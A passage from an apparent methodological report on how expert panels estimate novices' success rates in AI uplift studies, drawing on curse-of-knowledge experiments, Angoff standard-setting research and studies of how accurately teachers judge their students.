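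Hinds asked experts to think back to when they were learning the skill themselves, and gave them a list of problems that beginners commonly have, but neither remedy helped. The experts misjudged how hard each step would be to learn, even though they broke the task into as many steps as the beginners did. Giving a panel a careful list of steps, or a briefing on typical mistakes, may therefore not be enough to correct specialists' estimates.

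Secondary accounts disagree about the direction of the error. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, describes what appears to be the same study but reports that experienced salespeople's estimates were about twice as long as novices took. An underestimate is much more believable because both remedies involve reminding experts of difficulties, which would make sense only if their estimates were too short. It also fits the formula, since experts do the task quickly and their own times pull their estimates down.

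An organiser who trusted the blog's version would correct a panel's estimates in the wrong direction. Misjudging how long novices take also affects estimates of their success rates, because both dangerous tasks and uplift trials often have time limits. A specialist who thinks novices will learn a technique in two weeks, when most need ten, will expect far too many of them to finish in eight weeks.

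### What learning does to level and ranking

Hinds's experts differed from her beginners in many ways besides knowledge. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, avoided this problem by creating small amounts of expertise in the laboratory. They ran four experiments with 40 trivia questions. A separate group of 100 students had already answered the questions without preparation, which gave true success rates ranging from 2% to 89%, with an average of 44%.

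In the first experiment, 131 students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They went through the whole set three times.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own answers correct | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Average estimate for others | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Overestimate (points) | 9 | 11 | 12 |
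| Correlation of estimates with true rates | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

As the students learned, their level accuracy and ranking accuracy both got slightly worse. Most of the overestimate appeared in the first round, when students had seen each answer only once, and two more rounds added about three points.

In the second experiment, Tullis and Feder showed the correct answers to only half of the questions, chosen at random. Overestimation grew for those questions and stayed about the same for the others. Ranking accuracy fell slightly for both halves, so repetition alone seems to make people worse at judging which questions are hard. But ranking was better overall for the questions with answers, because seeing that an answer is obscure helps a person judge how many others will know it. A panel therefore needs some knowledge of the task to rank its steps, even though the same knowledge raises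 its estimates of novices' success.

In the third experiment, students no longer had to answer a question before estimating. They still learned the answers they saw, scoring 76% on those questions in a final test and 33% on the rest. But neither kind of accuracy in their estimates declined over the three rounds. This suggested that the earlier decline came from students having their own performance fresh in mind.

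The fourth experiment, with 352 students, tested that idea and gave it only partial support. The students first studied each answer between zero and three times. One group then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, while the other group made all its estimates before answering any questions. In both groups, more study led to much higher estimates. Studying an answer three times rather than not at all raised estimates by 1.13 standard deviations among those who answered first and 0.94 among those who estimated first. Ranking accuracy was about the same in both groups, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47.

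Estimating first therefore reduces the bias in level slightly but does not improve ranking. It is still worth doing because it takes no extra effort. These results suggest collecting specialists' estimates before they carry out or talk through a procedure, even though rehearsing it first might make it more vivid.

Tullis and Feder also examined why learning makes people worse at ranking questions by difficulty. They measured how closely each student's estimates followed that student's own experience of the questions (whether they got the answer and how long it took), and how well that experience predicted the true success rates. Learning made students' own experience a worse guide to what others knew. In the first two experiments, students sensibly relied on it less, but they had nothing better to use in its place and their estimates became noisier. Tullis and Feder conclude that ranking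 gets worse mainly because people lack good information about others, rather than because they fail to ignore what they know. They say their data cannot settle why students overestimate overall success rates.

This may be why urging people to correct for the bias works so poorly. In earlier studies that Tullis and Feder review, researchers warned people about the curse of knowledge, told them to take the other person's perspective, or rewarded them for ignoring what they knew, and none of this reduced the bias. Instructions telling a panel of specialists to think like beginners are therefore unlikely to help much.

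The experiments used trivia, which is very different from laboratory work, and the students were judging people much like themselves. The experiments may understate the problem for real specialists. The students knew they had learned the answers minutes earlier, which made that knowledge easy to discount. Specialists who learned their subject over twenty years may no longer be able to tell which parts an outsider would know.

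### The same effect in examination panels

Unlike these students, judges on examination panels have expertise. In a comparison by Chang and colleagues, all 16 judges gave higher estimates for items they had answered correctly than for items they had got wrong.

The curse of knowledge could explain this result, but so could the difficulty of the items. Items that a judge gets wrong tend to be harder for everyone, including the candidates. A judge with perfect insight into the candidates would also give those items lower estimates, so even a result of sixteen out of sixteen does not show that the judges were biased.

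To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare judges' estimates for the same item, so that the difficulty is fixed and only the judges' knowledge differs. Knowledgeable judges may still expect more of candidates on every item, but subtracting each judge's average from their estimates corrects for this. An uplift panel could run the same check by recording which steps each member has done and comparing members' estimates for each step.

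Verheggen and colleagues estimated that knowing an answer raises a judge's estimate of the success rate by about 9 percentage points. This effect is modest for an examination board choosing among competent judges. On a 100-item test, a judge who knew 90 of the answers would set a pass mark only 1.8 items higher than a judge who knew 70, because the two differ on just 20 items. But specialists on an uplift panel may know how to do every step, so the full 9 points could apply to every estimate. The effect also matters more when the true rate is low. If 5% of novices would succeed at a step, an estimate of 14% is nearly three times the true rate, although nobody has shown that the effect stays this large for such hard tasks.

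Margolis and colleagues found that judges gave higher estimates for items whose answers they already knew, but that telling judges the answers had no effect on their estimates. This suggests that having the answer is not enough to cause the bias.

One interpretation is that bias comes from fluency, because an answer feels easy to a doctor who has used it for years but not to one who reads it from a key. The rival explanation fits equally well, since giving a judge the answer to a hard item does not make the item easier for candidates. Margolis and colleagues' result therefore counts against the simplest version of the curse of knowledge, but it does not show how much of the remaining difference is bias.

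It also seems to conflict with Tullis and Feder's second experiment, in which showing students the answers raised their estimates. Those students had just tried each question themselves, and they saw the answers repeatedly until they knew most of them. An examination judge who glances at a key learns the material less thoroughly. If that difference explains the conflict, an organiser can brief non-specialists on what a dangerous task involves without giving them the specialists' bias. Training them until they could do the task themselves would be more likely to give them that bias.

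### When specialists underrate novices

Some specialists err in the opposite direction. People who work with their hands often believe that their skill cannot be learned from written instructions, and they may wrongly expect novices to fail. The Active Site team, for example, underestimated how many LLM users would keep their cells alive. The formula cannot produce this error because it always places the estimate between the novices' rate and the specialist's own, higher rate.

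*Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* (Larson and Billeter, 2017) found evidence that being good at an activity can make people less accurate judges of competitors. The paper draws on adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge what they see against the level they are used to. A specialist used to trained colleagues might therefore see a beginner's clumsy first attempts as hopeless, even if the beginner would succeed with a few more weeks. That would lower estimates of what novices can do, and it could also make weak and very weak performers hard to tell apart.

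Specialists may also be slow to notice that a tool has changed. Larrick and Feiler describe a study of consumers reading about a new allergy medicine. Those who already knew a lot about the subject learned less about the product than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. When the information was marked as new, the knowledgeable consumers paid attention and learned more than the others. A biologist who found a chatbot useless two years ago may make the same mistake with current models. Organisers can tell panelists what the current model can do that earlier ones could not.

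The evidence for overestimation is stronger because it includes experiments that randomly varied what people knew, while the evidence for underestimation is one planning assumption and some plausible psychology. But specialists may make both errors, to different degrees on different steps, so subtracting a fixed amount from every specialist's estimate could make some estimates worse. Asking panelists for their reasons is more useful. "They can look that up" and "you need good hands for that" suggest different errors, and an organiser can look for evidence on each.

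### Who should sit on the panel

Panels need specialists, because nobody else can say what the task requires, where it usually fails, or whether a proposed shortcut would work. But specialists' estimates of novices' success rates deserve less deference, and their confidence is not much of a guide to their accuracy. Larrick and Feiler describe a comparison in which information technology experts and undergraduates answered questions about the experts' field. Both groups gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value. The experts' best guesses were closer to the truth and their ranges were narrower, but in both groups fewer than half of the ranges contained the true value. A senior virologist may give a narrow range for novices' success rate only because they are used to being right about virology.

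People who learned the task recently should be less affected by the curse of knowledge, since Hinds found larger errors among people with more expertise. They could still have hindsight bias, so laboratory notebooks and dated records of failed attempts would be better evidence than their recollections. They are also a selected group. They succeeded, usually with a teacher to correct them, and those who gave up are not available to join the panel. A recent learner who reasons "I managed it, and I was nothing special" will overestimate how many untrained people would manage it alone.

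Superforecasters avoid the simplest form of the curse of knowledge because they have no skill at the task to project onto novices. They also had the lowest errors in the Active Site comparison, though not by a statistically reliable margin. But they depend on others to describe the task. If specialists write the description and leave out difficulties they no longer notice, the superforecasters will miss those difficulties too.

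Many organisers will want to mix specialists and non-specialists. Averaging will not remove the curse of knowledge, because the curse pushes specialists' estimates in the same direction. Suppose specialists' estimates are 20 points too high on average and non-specialists' are 5 points too high. A panel of ten specialists will be about 20 points too high, and so will a panel of a hundred. A panel with five of each will be about 12.5 points too high. An organiser who knew these biases in advance would use only non-specialists, but in practice nobody knows them, and mixing the groups protects against choosing the wrong one.

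A mixed panel should also publish each group's median with the overall figure, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for the laboratory trial. If specialists say 30% and everyone else says 8%, a single figure of 19% hides the panel's most useful finding, that the two groups disagree about novices.

Forecasters' past records are worth using when they exist. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which averaging the estimates of five judges worked well in a wide range of tests, even when the judges were chosen on just one earlier round of estimates. Relying on one top forecaster is riskier. Economists who had made an extreme prediction that came true did much worse than others on later predictions, probably because luck had played a large part in their success. A panel organiser should therefore judge forecasters by their average error over several questions and ignore a single bold forecast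 that came true.

Larrick and Feiler also suggest pairing subject experts with people who are skilled at structuring decisions, although they note that researchers have hardly studied this general skill. The organiser of an uplift panel could sensibly ask specialists to describe the task and its likely points of failure, then take estimates of success rates mainly from people with good forecasting records or direct experience of beginners. The specialists can still give estimates, which the organiser reports separately.

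Experience with beginners may be the most valuable qualification for a panelist and the easiest to overlook. According to Larrick and Feiler, people become expert at a judgment only if they get prompt, accurate feedback on it. Senior researchers get plenty of feedback on their own experiments but very little on what an untrained person would do in their laboratory. Instructors who run introductory practical classes see beginners fail every term. Feedback on eight companies did not help the students in Camerer and colleagues' study, so any advantage instructors have would need to come from years of watching learners.

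## Defining the novice: how accurately teachers and examiners judge their candidates

Teachers have experience with beginners that most uplift panelists lack. They watch the same learners for months, set them work and see the results. Researchers have spent decades comparing teachers' judgments of their students with the students' test results. The accuracy of those judgments is a reasonable guide to the best a panel could achieve, because a panel has the harder job of judging people none of its members has met.

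### How well teachers know their own students

*Teacher-Based Judgments of Academic Achievement* (Hoge and Coladarci, 1989) reviewed 16 studies that compared teachers' judgments with students' scores on a standardised test taken at about the same time. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.92, with a median of 0.66. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012) found a mean correlation of 0.63 and a median of 0.53 in 75 newer studies. *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (Kaufmann, 2024) combined both sets of studies with more recent work and found an average correlation of 0.58 across 122 studies and almost 86,000 students. A correlation of 0.58 means that teachers' judgments account for about a third of the variation in students' scores (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

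Errors in tests lower the correlation even for a teacher who knows the students perfectly. Correcting for these errors raises Kaufmann's average to 0.62, and also correcting for inconsistency in the teachers' judgments raises it to 0.65. The 0.62 figure is the better guide for a panel, because panelists' inconsistency adds to the error in their estimates.

Individual teachers vary in accuracy far more than these averages suggest. In one study that Hoge and Coladarci reviewed, the correlations for 31 teachers ranged from 0.03 to 0.90. Each figure comes from a single class, so chance explains some of the spread, but three other studies in the review also found that some teachers judge better than others.

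Seniority is a poor guide to which teachers judge accurately. *Putting teacher exam judgements under the microscope* (Bokhove, 2021) describes a review of 385 works, *A review on the accuracy of teacher judgments* (Urhahne and Wijnia, 2021), which found that teaching experience had little or no relation to accuracy and that familiarity with the assessment mattered more. *Absolute and Relative Judgment Accuracy* (Hosoya, Blömeke and colleagues, 2021), a German study of 39 teachers of young children, tested the teachers' knowledge of mathematics, of how to teach it and of teaching in general. None of the three scores predicted how well they judged the children's mathematical skills.

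Südkamp and colleagues found that teachers judge more accurately when they know which test they are judging and when they have to give a specific answer, such as the number of items a student will get right. In Hoge and Coladarci's older studies, the median correlation was 0.69 when teachers estimated results on the test itself and 0.62 when they gave a general rating. Accuracy is lower still for broad traits such as intelligence and creativity, for which *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (Machts, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016) found an average correlation of 0.43 across 33 studies. A panel should therefore estimate success on a fully described task, and an organiser should be wary of any method that starts by rating novices' general ability.

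A judge's accuracy also depends on whether they have seen people attempt the kind of task they are judging. Hosoya and colleagues describe a study by Dollinger in which kindergarten teachers judged children's mathematics in their last year before school, and primary teachers judged the same children a year or so later. The kindergarten teachers' judgments were much more weakly related to test results (a coefficient of 0.36, compared with 0.58 for the primary teachers), most likely because they had fewer chances to see the children do mathematics, even though they knew them well. A biologist who has lectured to hundreds of undergraduates but never supervised them in the lab is in a similar position.

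Teachers may judge weak students least accurately. In Coladarci's study of eight teachers, which is also in Hoge and Coladarci's review, teachers predicted whether each student would get each item right. They were correct about 88% of the time for the top quarter of students and about 60% of the time for the bottom quarter. This gap could be a by-product of optimism. Someone who knows nothing about the students and predicts success on every item will be right 90% of the time for a student who scores 90% and 40% of the time for one who scores 40%. Coladarci suspected that the teachers had a habit of this kind.

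That habit would do little harm in a class where most answers are correct, but it would ruin an estimate for a task that most people fail. There is a hint of it in forecasts of longer efforts too. In *University teacher judgments in problem-based learning*, 14 teachers estimated, early in the first year, each student's chance of completing that year and the whole degree. Their estimates predicted who would finish, but they predicted success better than failure.

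### A good ranking and a wrong level

Nearly all these results concern ranking accuracy, which can be high even when the estimates themselves are far off. Here are invented estimates by two teachers for the same five students:

| | Actual score | Teacher A's estimate | Teacher B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Student 2 | 30% | 55% | 20% |
| Student 3 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
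| Student 4 | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Student 5 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Correlation with actual scores | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | | 20 | 8 |
| Students scoring 50% or more | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Teacher A's predictions are wrong by 20 points on average, even though they correlate perfectly with the students' scores, which is the usual measure of accuracy in this literature. Teacher A expects all five students to reach 50%, when only two do. Teacher B has a lower but still good correlation and correctly predicts that two students will reach 50%, though one of the students B picks is wrong. An uplift panel has to estimate the share of people who get past a threshold, so it needs members like Teacher B, and a record of high correlations would not identify them.

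Far fewer studies test whether teachers judge their students' absolute level correctly. Oudman, van de Pol and van Gog (2023), in *Effects of cue availability on primary school teachers' accuracy and confidence*, describe teachers' judgments of mathematics performance as typically too optimistic. In one study they cite, before primary teachers began regularly collecting answers from their classes, their estimates were off by an average of 10.4 items on a 25-item test. Bates and Nettelbeck found that teachers placed students' reading about 6 to 12 months ahead of their test results. Carmichael, in *Discrepancies between standardised testing and teacher judgements*, notes that up to 75% of the teachers in that study misjudged their students in absolute terms, although their judgments correlated moderately with the test results.

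Urhahne and Wijnia conclude from 40 years of research that teachers tend to overestimate achievement on standardised tests. Bokhove reports that they call the overestimation mild, while Djaker, Ganimian and Sabarwal (2023), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, read the same review as finding an average difference near zero. The average difference can be small even if teachers make large errors about particular classes or subjects. Hosoya and colleagues found that the German teachers in their study judged the children's level well.

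Djaker and colleagues found much larger errors in India and Bangladesh. They asked 46 teachers in the Indian city of Pune and 403 in Bangladesh to estimate the scores of randomly chosen students from their own classes. The estimates were off by an average of 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the country and subject. Teachers mostly overestimated mathematics scores, but in Bangladesh they mostly underestimated language scores. They also ranked students within a class poorly, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.35.

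In India, teachers made their largest errors on the weakest students, overestimating the bottom third of each class by 30 points in mathematics and the top third by 16. In Bangladesh, they overestimated the bottom third by 19 points and underestimated the top third by 6. Part of this pattern would appear even if the teachers' estimates were sensible. The bottom third on any test includes students who had a bad day, so a teacher who knew everyone's true ability would still seem to overestimate that group and underestimate the top third. Teachers who know little about individual students should also keep their estimates near the average, which has the same effect. But neither effect explains why the Indian teachers overestimated all three groups.

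The Bangladeshi teachers were confident in their estimates, and most admitted they were surprised to learn where their students stood nationally. The most confident teachers were somewhat more accurate than the others but still quite inaccurate. Estimates for single topics and items were no more precise than estimates for the whole test. The five-month gap between the test and the survey in Bangladesh may have made the task harder, but in India teachers saw the test and often gave their estimates the day students sat it.

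### Picturing someone on the borderline

These teachers were all judging named students, whereas the Angoff procedure asks judges to imagine a type of person. In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) tested how much accuracy is lost as a result. They asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their 724 students would do on each item of a 50-item district-wide science test. The teachers made one set of estimates for all their students and another for the borderline group. Neither set was very accurate, but the estimates for the whole group were better than those for the borderline students.

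Impara and Plake point out that the Angoff procedure requires judges to form an idea of the borderline candidate and then estimate how that candidate will perform. Comparing teachers' errors about the whole class with their errors about borderline students helps separate these two steps. Teachers do not have to imagine their own class, so their errors about the whole group must come largely from estimating performance. The extra error about borderline students probably comes from forming an idea of who they are, although borderline groups are also smaller, which makes their actual results noisier and harder to predict. If this is right, a better description of the novice will remove only part of a panel's error.

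The conditions were favourable because the teachers had taught the students and knew the school subject being tested. An uplift panelist usually has no real group of novices to think of.

But some panels have done well. *Validity of Item Performance Estimates from an Angoff Standard Setting Study* (Irwin, Plake and Impara, 2000) examined workshops that set the pass mark for a certificate in financial management, with 29 judges in 1996 and 30 in 1997. The researchers concluded that the judges' estimates for borderline candidates were valid. Two of the three had also run the study of science teachers, so the different result is unlikely to come from a difference in the researchers' outlook.

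The setting may explain this result. Candidates for a professional certificate have prepared for a known syllabus, and the judges probably work with people much like them. These workshops normally include training, practice and discussion. Many also show judges how real candidates did on each item, which makes estimates more accurate even if the judges have little insight of their own. An uplift panel can copy the training and discussion, but usually not the shared syllabus or the familiar candidates. The certification result is therefore better evidence for preparing panels well than for trusting experts' estimates of novices in general.

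Judges seem to be better at ordering items by difficulty than at estimating success rates, but accounts differ on how well they order them. Katz (2019), in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, cites a review that found teachers and item writers fairly proficient at ordering items. Bokhove's summary of Urhahne and Wijnia describes teachers as only moderately accurate. An organiser can reasonably use a panel's ranking to separate a task's hardest steps from its easiest, but the order of two steps with similar estimates is weak evidence of which is harder.

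Katz also offers an explanation of how judges estimate success rates. In laboratory experiments on probability judgments, people's answers best fit a model in which they recall similar past cases and count how often the event happened. A teacher who remembers twenty comparable students trying a similar problem, five of them successfully, would say 25%. If panelists work this way, which nobody has yet shown directly, their estimates can be only as good as the set of cases they remember.

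Knowing a subject does not give a judge memories of how the relevant candidates perform. Katz gives the example of a test for people who want to become French teachers. An experienced French teacher has mostly watched schoolchildren speak French, whereas someone who trains teachers has watched many candidates of the right kind. On an uplift panel, an instructor may have seen hundreds of beginners work without AI, but few people have watched many beginners attempt a long laboratory task with a current model. A panelist may therefore estimate p0 from experience but p1 by reasoning about the tool, so organisers should ask for the basis of each estimate separately.

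### What novices should do and what they would do

Judges on examination panels often confuse predicting how a borderline candidate would perform on an item with deciding how a successful candidate should perform, which is a matter of policy. If 60% of borderline nursing candidates would get a question about a common drug right, a judge who feels that every nurse should know the answer may still write down 95%. Someone reading that estimate can't tell whether the judge was making a prediction or setting a standard.

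Katz describes a study in which McGinty took notes on panelists' discussions and found that the panelists were particularly confused about which decisions were policy and how they were meant to apply their expertise. In another study, panelists who set the lowest pass marks said they had thought about the testing requirements of a federal education law, while those who set higher ones had not. Panels can legitimately weigh such considerations when they choose a standard, but should not when they estimate how many people will answer a question correctly.

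An uplift panel doesn't set a pass mark, which removes one source of confusion, but panelists can still confuse what novices should be able to do with what they would do. "Anyone with a chemistry degree should be able to manage that" sounds like a forecast but is often an opinion about what chemistry degrees ought to teach. Panelists may also know that a high estimate will lead to tighter safeguards, and those with strong opinions about the model may let those opinions affect their estimates.

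Organisers can address this in training by telling panelists which parts of the meeting concern policy and which concern prediction, and by having them make practice estimates before the real ones. For an uplift panel, the practice should include at least one task that any competent person ought to manage but many beginners fail, so that panelists notice when they have answered the wrong question. Organisers can also replace the word "should" throughout the materials and ask, "Of 100 people who fit this description and start the task, how many would finish it?" Panelists can record any views about safeguards elsewhere.

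### What to tell the panel about the novice

Published definitions of a novice usually specify one or two characteristics and leave the rest open. Clymer and colleagues' safety case specifies experience and money, while Anthropic's threshold and Amazon's study specify education. Panelists who have to give a number will each fill the gaps with different assumptions.

Katz recommends describing a borderline candidate as a list of skills with a level for each, such as "knowledge of common French idioms" in place of "knowledge of French idioms". Without the level, judges cannot compare the person with the demands of an item. The same principle works for an uplift panel:

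| Characteristic | Too vague | Specific enough to estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Education | "Some science background" | Two years of a biology degree, with no laboratory work outside class |
| Time | "A few months" | Up to 20 hours a week for six months |
| Money | "Limited funds" | $10,000 in total |
| Equipment | "Basic equipment" | A stocked teaching laboratory, with no instructor |
| Skill with AI | "Has access to AI" | Has used a chatbot weekly for a year; uses one named model, with its usual safeguards |
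| Persistence | "Motivated" | Keeps trying after failures until the time runs out |
| Who counts | "A novice" | Everyone who fits the description and starts the task |

The values are examples, and each should match the decision the estimate will inform. Apart from the AI itself, all of them must be the same with and without AI. If a panelist imagines that the LLM group is also more determined or better funded, the estimated uplift will include the effect of determination or money.

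Definitions of a novice can easily leave out equipment and persistence, and both can change a panel's answer a great deal. Participants in the Active Site trial had a laboratory, whereas someone working alone would first have to obtain one, so a panel might give very different answers for the two cases. In the same trial, the success rate at keeping cells alive was about ten percentage points higher among people who attended nearly every session than among all participants. Two panelists could have disagreed by that much and both been right if one pictured a dedicated novice and the other a typical volunteer.

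Skill with AI needs the most careful wording because it covers both the person and the product. An estimate for models run without safety filters, as in the Active Site trial, does not apply to a public product with safeguards, or vice versa. Panelists also need to know whether the novice can tell when a model is wrong, or at least what experience the novice has of checking its answers.

A description of novices should list their training and resources, such as courses, hours and funds, and say little about what they can do. Examiners define the borderline candidate by abilities because the pass mark is meant to represent a level of ability. A panel judging uplift, however, has to estimate novices' ability at the task. Describing a novice as "competent at basic laboratory technique" assumes part of what the panel is supposed to estimate, and panelists who take it at face value will give high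 estimates for every step that depends on technique.

Katz warns that people give more weight to details they can read in a description than to details they must infer. If the description spends a long paragraph on the novice's degree and mentions the time limit only in passing, panelists will probably give the degree too much weight. The organiser can run a short pilot to decide which details to include, giving a few people two versions of the description that differ in one characteristic. If their estimates barely change, that characteristic can be left out.

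Katz also suggests that judges think of specific real people who fit the definition, since this may help them draw on the same memories for every item. Uplift panelists can do this privately and record how many such people they have watched attempt something similar. The number will often be zero, which helps readers decide how much weight to give the estimate. Any people they have watched will mostly be students who had a teacher at hand, so panelists have to adjust for the novice working alone.

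### The average novice or the most able one

Even a complete description fits people of very different ability, and a panel must know which of them the estimate concerns. Suppose 1,000 novices fit the description. The success rates below are invented:

| Group | Number of people | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least able | 800 | 1% | 2% | +1 | 2.0 |
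| Middle | 150 | 8% | 14% | +6 | 1.75 |
| Most able | 50 | 40% | 50% | +10 | 1.25 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 4% | 6.2% | +2.2 | 1.55 |

A panelist asked about "a typical novice" will picture someone from the largest group and estimate a 1% success rate without AI. One asked about "a capable novice" may say 40%. The true average is 4%, and the 50 most able people account for half of the successes. Three panelists who agree on every figure in the table could still give baselines of 1%, 4% and 40%. The organiser would think the panel was badly divided, and the mean of their answers, 15%, would not describe any group.

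The choice also changes how large AI's effect appears. In this example, the effect is largest for the least able group when measured as a ratio, but largest for the most able group when measured in points. Real effects could follow a different pattern, because more able people may be better at spotting a model's mistakes or may need its help less. Asking panelists about each group separately would show which pattern they expect.

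A risk model that multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success needs the average success rate among everyone who tries. With 1,000 attempts, an average rate of 4% gives 40 successes. Using the most able group's 40% rate instead would give 400, ten times too many. The most able group's rate is appropriate only if the model counts only that group's attempts.

Some decisions depend on whether anyone succeeds at all. If n people make independent attempts, each with a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten people drawn at random from the 1,000, this is 34% without AI and 47% with it. AI therefore raises the chance of success by 2.2 points for one person but by about 14 points for the group. It is safer to ask panelists for p and have the modeller apply the formula than to have panelists do the calculation in their heads. The formula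 would overstate the chance if the ten people shared the same mistakes or the same bad advice.

AI may also change who tries. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 people, only the 50 most able would try without AI, and 20 of them would succeed. With AI, all 1,000 try and 62 succeed. Successes have roughly tripled, but the success rate among those who try has fallen from 40% to 6.2%, so a panel that compared the two rates would report a large negative uplift. To avoid this, the panel should estimate both success rates for the same fixed group of people, and the organiser should ask separately how many people would try with and without AI.

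## Wording the questions: single steps, whole tasks and comparisons

Even panelists who picture the same novice can give very different estimates depending on how the organiser words the question. An organiser can ask how many novices would finish the whole task, how many would get through each step, or which of two tasks novices would find harder.

A risk model needs the rate at which novices complete the whole task. Asking panelists for that rate directly also covers what a list of steps tends to leave out, such as people giving up, running out of time or going back to fix an earlier mistake. But few panelists have watched anyone attempt a long dangerous task from start to finish, so most have no similar cases on which to base an estimate.

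Single steps are closer to what panelists have seen, such as beginners learning one laboratory technique. Estimates for each step also show where the panel expects AI to help, which helps a developer decide what to guard. But someone has to combine the estimates, and multiplying them works only if each question is about people who have already completed the earlier steps.

Suppose half of novices have a 90% chance at each of two steps and the other half have a 10% chance. Then 41% of all novices would finish both steps. The average success rate across all novices is 50% for each step, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%. This is too low because most of the people who reach the second step come from the abler half. If a panelist is asked how many of "100 people who have finished step 1" would also finish step 2, the correct answer is 82, and 0.50 × 0.82 gives 41%.

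Comparisons are the easiest questions for panelists, who only have to say which of two steps more novices would fail. But the ranking cannot be used in a risk model until someone connects it to actual success rates.

### Ranking difficulty and stating it

Research on examination panels suggests that people are better at ranking difficulty than at estimating it. In a 2004 review of studies of the Angoff procedure, Brandon was reasonably confident that judges' estimates put test items in roughly the order of their real difficulty. The estimates probably differ from the real values too often and in inconsistent ways, though what judges do between rounds may help. If every estimate were 15 points too high, an organiser could subtract 15 points, but inconsistent errors can't be corrected that way.

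Studies differ on how well judges rank items by difficulty. Hoffman and colleagues (2010) gave judges a rating scale marked with items of known difficulty, and the judges' average ratings had correlations of 0.65 to 0.73 with actual difficulty. Bramley (2020), in *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, treats 0.6 as typical of published Angoff studies, but cites one by Dwyer with correlations of only 0.39 to 0.49. Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023), in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, found correlations of 0.83 and 0.84 for eight medical academics judging two tests for final-year students. Part of this variation may come from the tests, since any panel will get a higher correlation on a test that mixes very easy items with very hard ones.

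If estimates and true rates both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.7 means that the panel puts about three-quarters of pairs of items in the right order, compared with half by guessing. A correlation of 0.6 is much less useful for predicting the success rates themselves. Even after an organiser corrects the estimates for overall bias and spread, the typical error is still 80% of the error from assuming that every item has the average rate (√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8).

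Bramley simulated the effect of this on a pass mark. The simulated judges had to carry a pass mark from one 60-mark test to another. Their estimates had the right average and spread, so their only errors were random ones about particular items. With a correlation of 0.6, the new pass mark was within one mark of the correct one about half the time and at least three marks out about a quarter of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, which Bramley considers very optimistic, it was within one mark 75% to 80% of the time. A real panel can also get the average and spread wrong.

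Bramley also reports that Tom Benton, a colleague who studied how well judges sort items by difficulty, found that results from fewer than ten real examinees can give a more accurate order of difficulty than expert judgment. If a step in a dangerous task has a harmless equivalent, watching eight beginners attempt the equivalent may therefore be a better guide to the step's relative difficulty than asking eight specialists. But eight beginners are far too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since one success in eight attempts is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 47%.

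### Whether comparisons work better than ratings

In *Accounting for unit of scale in standard setting methodologies*, Heldsinger (2006) had judges assess the same test in two ways. In one exercise, they rated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that a student who just met the standard would answer each item correctly. In the other, they chose the harder item in each pair. Some of these items represented the standard, so that the comparisons would also produce a pass mark.

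The ratings and the comparisons put the items in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.95. The comparisons matched the real difficulties no better than the ratings did, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.80. But the pass marks were very different, at 16.08 from the ratings and 7.10 from the comparisons.

The disagreement came from the spread of the judgments. The difficulties implied by the ratings were only half as spread out as those in the students' results, while those implied by the comparisons were more than twice as spread out. Comparisons can exaggerate differences because the usual statistical models place two items far apart when judges nearly always agree on which is harder. If every judge correctly picked the harder of two items that 45% and 40% of students answer correctly, the models would place the items far apart despite the similar success rates. Once Heldsinger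 had adjusted both sets of judgments to match the spread of the students' results, the pass marks were similar.

Comparisons therefore spare panelists from estimating a success rate, which they do badly, but do not necessarily improve the ranking. To get a rate from comparisons, an organiser has to include tasks with measured results. For example, panelists might judge a new step to be harder for novices than keeping cells alive, which 55% of the internet-only group managed in the Active Site trial, but easier than assembling DNA, which 18% managed. That would put the new step's success rate between 18% and 55%, a wide range but one based on measured results, provided that the time limit, equipment and novices were similar.

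### Hard steps look easier than they are

Judges tend to bunch their estimates towards the middle. Bramley cites studies from 1953 and 2014 in which judges overestimated the difficulty of easy items and underestimated the difficulty of hard ones.

Tavakol and colleagues published their most and least consistent judges' ratings of 20 questions from the second test, and these show the same pattern. They compared each rating with the success rate of a student at the overall level implied by that judge's ratings, so a judge's general optimism or pessimism does not affect the comparison. On questions that fewer than 40% of such students would get right, the most consistent judge's estimates averaged 42%, while the correct average was 32%. The least consistent judge's estimates averaged 54%, while the correct average was 28%. Both judges underestimated success on all three of the easiest questions.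 Across all eight judges, the average error was about 14 points per question, despite the high correlations.

Panels that set standards for a US national school assessment in 1992 had similar trouble. According to the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017), their ratings correlated with students' expected performance at 0.78 to 0.93. But when evaluators calculated one standard from the easy questions and another from the difficult ones, the difficult questions gave the higher standard in all 18 comparisons. In eighth-grade mathematics, 47% of students reached the "Proficient" standard based on the easy questions, and only 14% reached the one based on the difficult questions.

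This gap suggests that panelists expected too little of borderline students on easy questions, too much on difficult ones, or both. The National Academies attribute it to panelists taking difficulty into account, but the assessment's scale already allows for difficulty, so consistent panelists should have reached about the same standard from either set of questions.

It is unclear whether Impara and Plake's study fits the usual pattern. Tavakol and colleagues cite it as evidence for the pattern, but according to other summaries, the teachers typically underestimated borderline students, and did so more often on difficult items.

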